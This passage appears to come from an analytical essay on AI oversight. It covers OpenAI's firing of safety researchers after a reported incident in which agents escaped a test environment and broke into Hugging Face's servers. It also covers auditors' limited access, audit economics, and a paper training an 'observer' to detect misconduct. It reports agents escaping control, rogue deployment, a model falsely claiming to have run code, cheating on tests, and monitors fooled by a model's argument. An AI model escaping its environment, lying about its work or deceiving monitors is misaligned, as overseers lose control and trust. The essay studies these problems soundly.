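A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows that people with rare knowledge of a company's models can be in a weak position. In July, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. It asked METR to investigate. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the safety researcher Tomek Korbak was METR's technical point of contact and that a colleague, Mikita Balesni,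 also worked on the investigation. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed both of them, along with Jasmine Wang, a program manager on the safety team.

CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* quotes OpenAI as saying that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company also said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told *Fortune* that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not disclose the specific violations or link them to METR.

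The researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say they do not believe they went beyond their job mandates. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, and the letter says he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. According to the letter, she asked the IT department to remove her access, the department did not, and when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes. All three deny leaking a story to the press about new OpenAI models that would be harder to monitor.

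An outsider can't settle who is right, because OpenAI hasn't published the findings of its investigation and the researchers are describing their own conduct. The researchers say in their letter that OpenAI was still developing its internal policies for the Hugging Face investigation while the work went on. If so, the policies are less likely to have been clear, and the researchers could easily have broken them in good faith.

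Both accounts are about who may pass information to whom. Two of Crozier and Friedberg's four sources of power are links with the outside world and control over how information travels. Korbak's role as METR's contact involved both, but it did not protect him. The tobacco factory's maintenance workers were protected by the threat of a strike, which OpenAI's safety staff lack because the models run without them. The letter says that people who work on safety "see risks before anyone else", but they can't necessarily do anything about those risks.

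Safety staff might gain more leverage if they acted together, as the maintenance workers did. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called *Pacing the Frontier*, although signing a petition harms a company much less than going on strike.

The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end or restrict METR's work there. METR's *Updates*, a list of its publications, includes a test of OpenAI's internal monitoring dated October 22. A METR employee and a Redwood Research employee had spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system and found several new ones. Co-operation had therefore not stopped altogether, but much of the testing may have taken place before the dismissals.

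### What outside auditors may see

METR has had more access than most outsiders. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says METR could use the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May. The companies also shared non-public information, such as how they used these models internally. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people knowing.

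A company wouldn't choose to advertise that conclusion. The companies had no right to approve the final report, according to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*. But METR had to agree terms with them before it saw anything, and the law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) describes advising it on how to structure the project and negotiate the agreements. METR doesn't need the companies' money, because it runs on donations and raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August. It does need their goodwill, because donors can't give it access to unreleased models. A company that disliked one report could decline to take part in the next. A law could remove that option, and Secure AI Now treats the project as an example of what Congress should require.

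Companies can also limit the time period that investigators can examine. In September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI why it had given METR and Redwood data from only part of the Hugging Face incident, and whether the two organizations had unrestricted access to the agents' prompt logs for the whole incident. These questions come from a critic and don't prove that OpenAI refused a request. But the period covered matters to any investigator, because even a complete record of one week doesn't show what the agents did the week before.

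An auditor's access to a model could mean sending it prompts and reading its replies, recording its activations on the company's computers, or taking away a copy of the weights. Only the last two would let the auditor use an NLA. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access, which could mean any of the three.

The newest American commitments leave this open too. On December 3, 2026, the White House announced dates for an accord that six companies had signed in September: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. By December 31, each will "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the five dated commitments, none of which specifies what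 the auditor may inspect. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. A company could meet the deadline by hiring either a firm that interviews staff and reads policies or one that records activations.

Auditors themselves have complained about the gap. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors, and Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that a credible market would keep careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both writers work in auditing and so have an interest in rules that favour established firms, but the worry about undercutting is a good one.

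Suppose that a thorough audit costs $2 million and detects 90% of hidden aims, while a superficial one costs $200,000 and detects 15%. If half of all companies buy each kind and the public can't tell which, a clean result lowers a 10% chance of a hidden aim to about 5%, instead of the roughly 1% that a thorough audit would justify. A company that paid ten times as much gets no more credit for it, and one that suspects it has something to hide has another reason to buy the cheaper audit. Arrow described this kind of hidden-information problem, except that here the auditor also knows more than the public.

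Companies have good reasons to be careful about what they share. METR reported in August that attackers had stolen a key to public models and had later probed its systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information, but a similar theft from an auditor that held a model's weights could be far more serious. METR (2026) shares information about unreleased models only with the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models by codename. This precaution seems wise, though it means that even within METR, most staff have to trust a few colleagues.

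Auditors could get closer access. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reports that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's, Sam Altman, have both said they would welcome outside evaluators into their companies. A letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton set out conditions in response. Korbak and colleagues describe Altman's promise as ongoing access like an employee's, which might well include interpretability tools. The company can also end an employee's access when it chooses, and Korbak recalls a security guard taking his badge.

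Diakopoulos (2026) points out in *Auditing AI Behavior* that audits don't guarantee accountability, because regulators, courts or the public must first understand the results and then act on them. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. If so, audit results become harder to understand and act on, and a regulator who had just learned how to question an auditor about one tool might have to start again with the next.

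### Models that read models

Other AI models do much of the reading, including NLAs, which start as copies of the model they read, and the Claude models that ran and graded the auditing game. An overseer who accepts the result settles one question about the target model but then has several new questions about the models that read it.

A reader that shares the target's weights may have the same faults. If training has taught a model to overlook its own shortcuts, a copy may overlook them too. A model from another developer might not, but it would lack whatever advantage comes from sharing the weights. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) tried to measure that advantage.

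The researchers trained an open model, Qwen3.6-27B, to play an additional role, the observer, which answers questions about the assistant that talks to users. Both roles use the same weights, so any information the assistant computes is available to the observer. The assistant doesn't receive the observer's answers.

Training rewarded the observer for accurately answering questions whose answers the researchers could check. In one exercise, the observer read a user's request and answered questions predicting features of the assistant's reply. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the questions and answers from five replies that the researchers had sampled for each request. In another exercise, a hidden instruction made the assistant use a particular style, such as talking like a pirate, and the observer had to explain the style without seeing the instruction.

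A later stage asked how the assistant would behave if someone edited the request. The observer gave a probability *p*, and the researchers ran the assistant repeatedly to estimate the true frequency *q*. They scored the answer by the squared error,

(*p* − *q*)².

If the assistant lied in 3 out of 10 samples, an observer that answered 0.9 would have a squared error of 0.36, and one that answered 0.4 would have a squared error of 0.01. Squared error penalizes exaggerating the assistant's faults as much as playing them down by the same amount.

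The researchers then tested the observer on kinds of misconduct it had not trained on, such as lying under pressure and cheating on programming tests. They measured how often it rated a randomly chosen bad transcript as more suspicious than a randomly chosen innocent one. Guessing would score 0.5. The observer averaged 0.907, compared with 0.776 for asking the assistant directly, 0.796 for a tool that answers questions about activations, and 0.828 for a more capable outside model that read the transcript. In one case, the assistant claimed to have run code and repeated the claim when the user asked, but the observer correctly reported that the assistant had not run it.

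Two larger models, trained on the same questions and answers but without Qwen's weights, averaged only 0.684 and 0.647. The paper presents this as evidence that access to the model's internals helps. Access probably does help, but less than these figures suggest, because the outside model without that training did much better than either. When the observer and an outside model both reasoned before answering, they did about equally well. The observer's advantage may therefore depend on how the overseer asks.

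Relying on an observer is a little like asking a repairer what went wrong, after years of paying him to describe his work truthfully whenever someone could check. Overseers most want answers to questions they can't check, such as whether the model could have found the software fault it said it couldn't find. The tests on new kinds of misconduct give some reason to expect honesty on those questions too, but some of the tests are small, and the one on cheating used only 40 transcripts.

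This training at least avoids retraining a model until a detector stops flagging it. An observer scores well by accurately reporting that the assistant cheated, so making the assistant look innocent would not improve its score. On average, the other monitoring methods also worked better on the assistant after this training than before.

Overseers could depend less on any one reader by using several, preferably from different developers, but this would not protect them against a mistake that all the readers make. Anthropic's new monitors, for instance, accepted Mythos 5's written argument that its surroundings were simulated, and a monitor from another company might have accepted it too.

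### Who can repeat a reading

A defender of interpretability could reply that all these dependencies are milder than the one in the tobacco workshop. Anyone with a frozen copy of a model can repeat a reading as often as they like, whereas a repair happens once, inside a casing. If two analysts disagree, a third can run the same tool again or try another. Analysts can also publish their methods, while the maintenance workers hid the plans. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code, along with NLAs for popular open models that anyone can try on Neuronpedia. The skill is also not confined to one team, since another researcher, Chalnev, had independently arrived at a closely related method.

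This reply is convincing inside a company, because an executive who doubts the interpretability team can have a second team repeat the work. The first team knows this, so it has less room to exaggerate. In the tobacco workshop, nobody could check a repair this way.

Outside the company, the reply holds only for people who have the model's weights. Anyone can repeat a published reading of an open model, but they can't run an NLA on Claude Opus 4.6 without Anthropic's permission. They can check the method, but they have to rely on Anthropic's account of what it found. Access to the public version of a model may not help either. Opus 4.6's preference for rewarded even numbers did not seem to reproduce in the public version, so a customer checking for it would probably have found nothing. Customers are in some ways like Heiland's couriers, who had to guess how the delivery software treated them.

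Publication also lets the company choose what to show. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 transcripts contain signs of deception. The company could publish accurate, repeatable readings of 100 others and leave readers with the wrong impression. An auditor who picked 50 of the 1,000 at random would have about a 93% chance of including at least one with signs of deception.

The auditor could do this without holding the weights. The company could run the tool on its own computers, using transcripts the auditor chose, and hand over the complete output. The auditor would still have to recognize the evidence and trust that the company had used the right model, but the company would no longer decide which readings anyone else saw. The auditors the six companies have promised to hire could ask for this in their contracts, but the accord's dated commitments wouldn't require the companies to agree.
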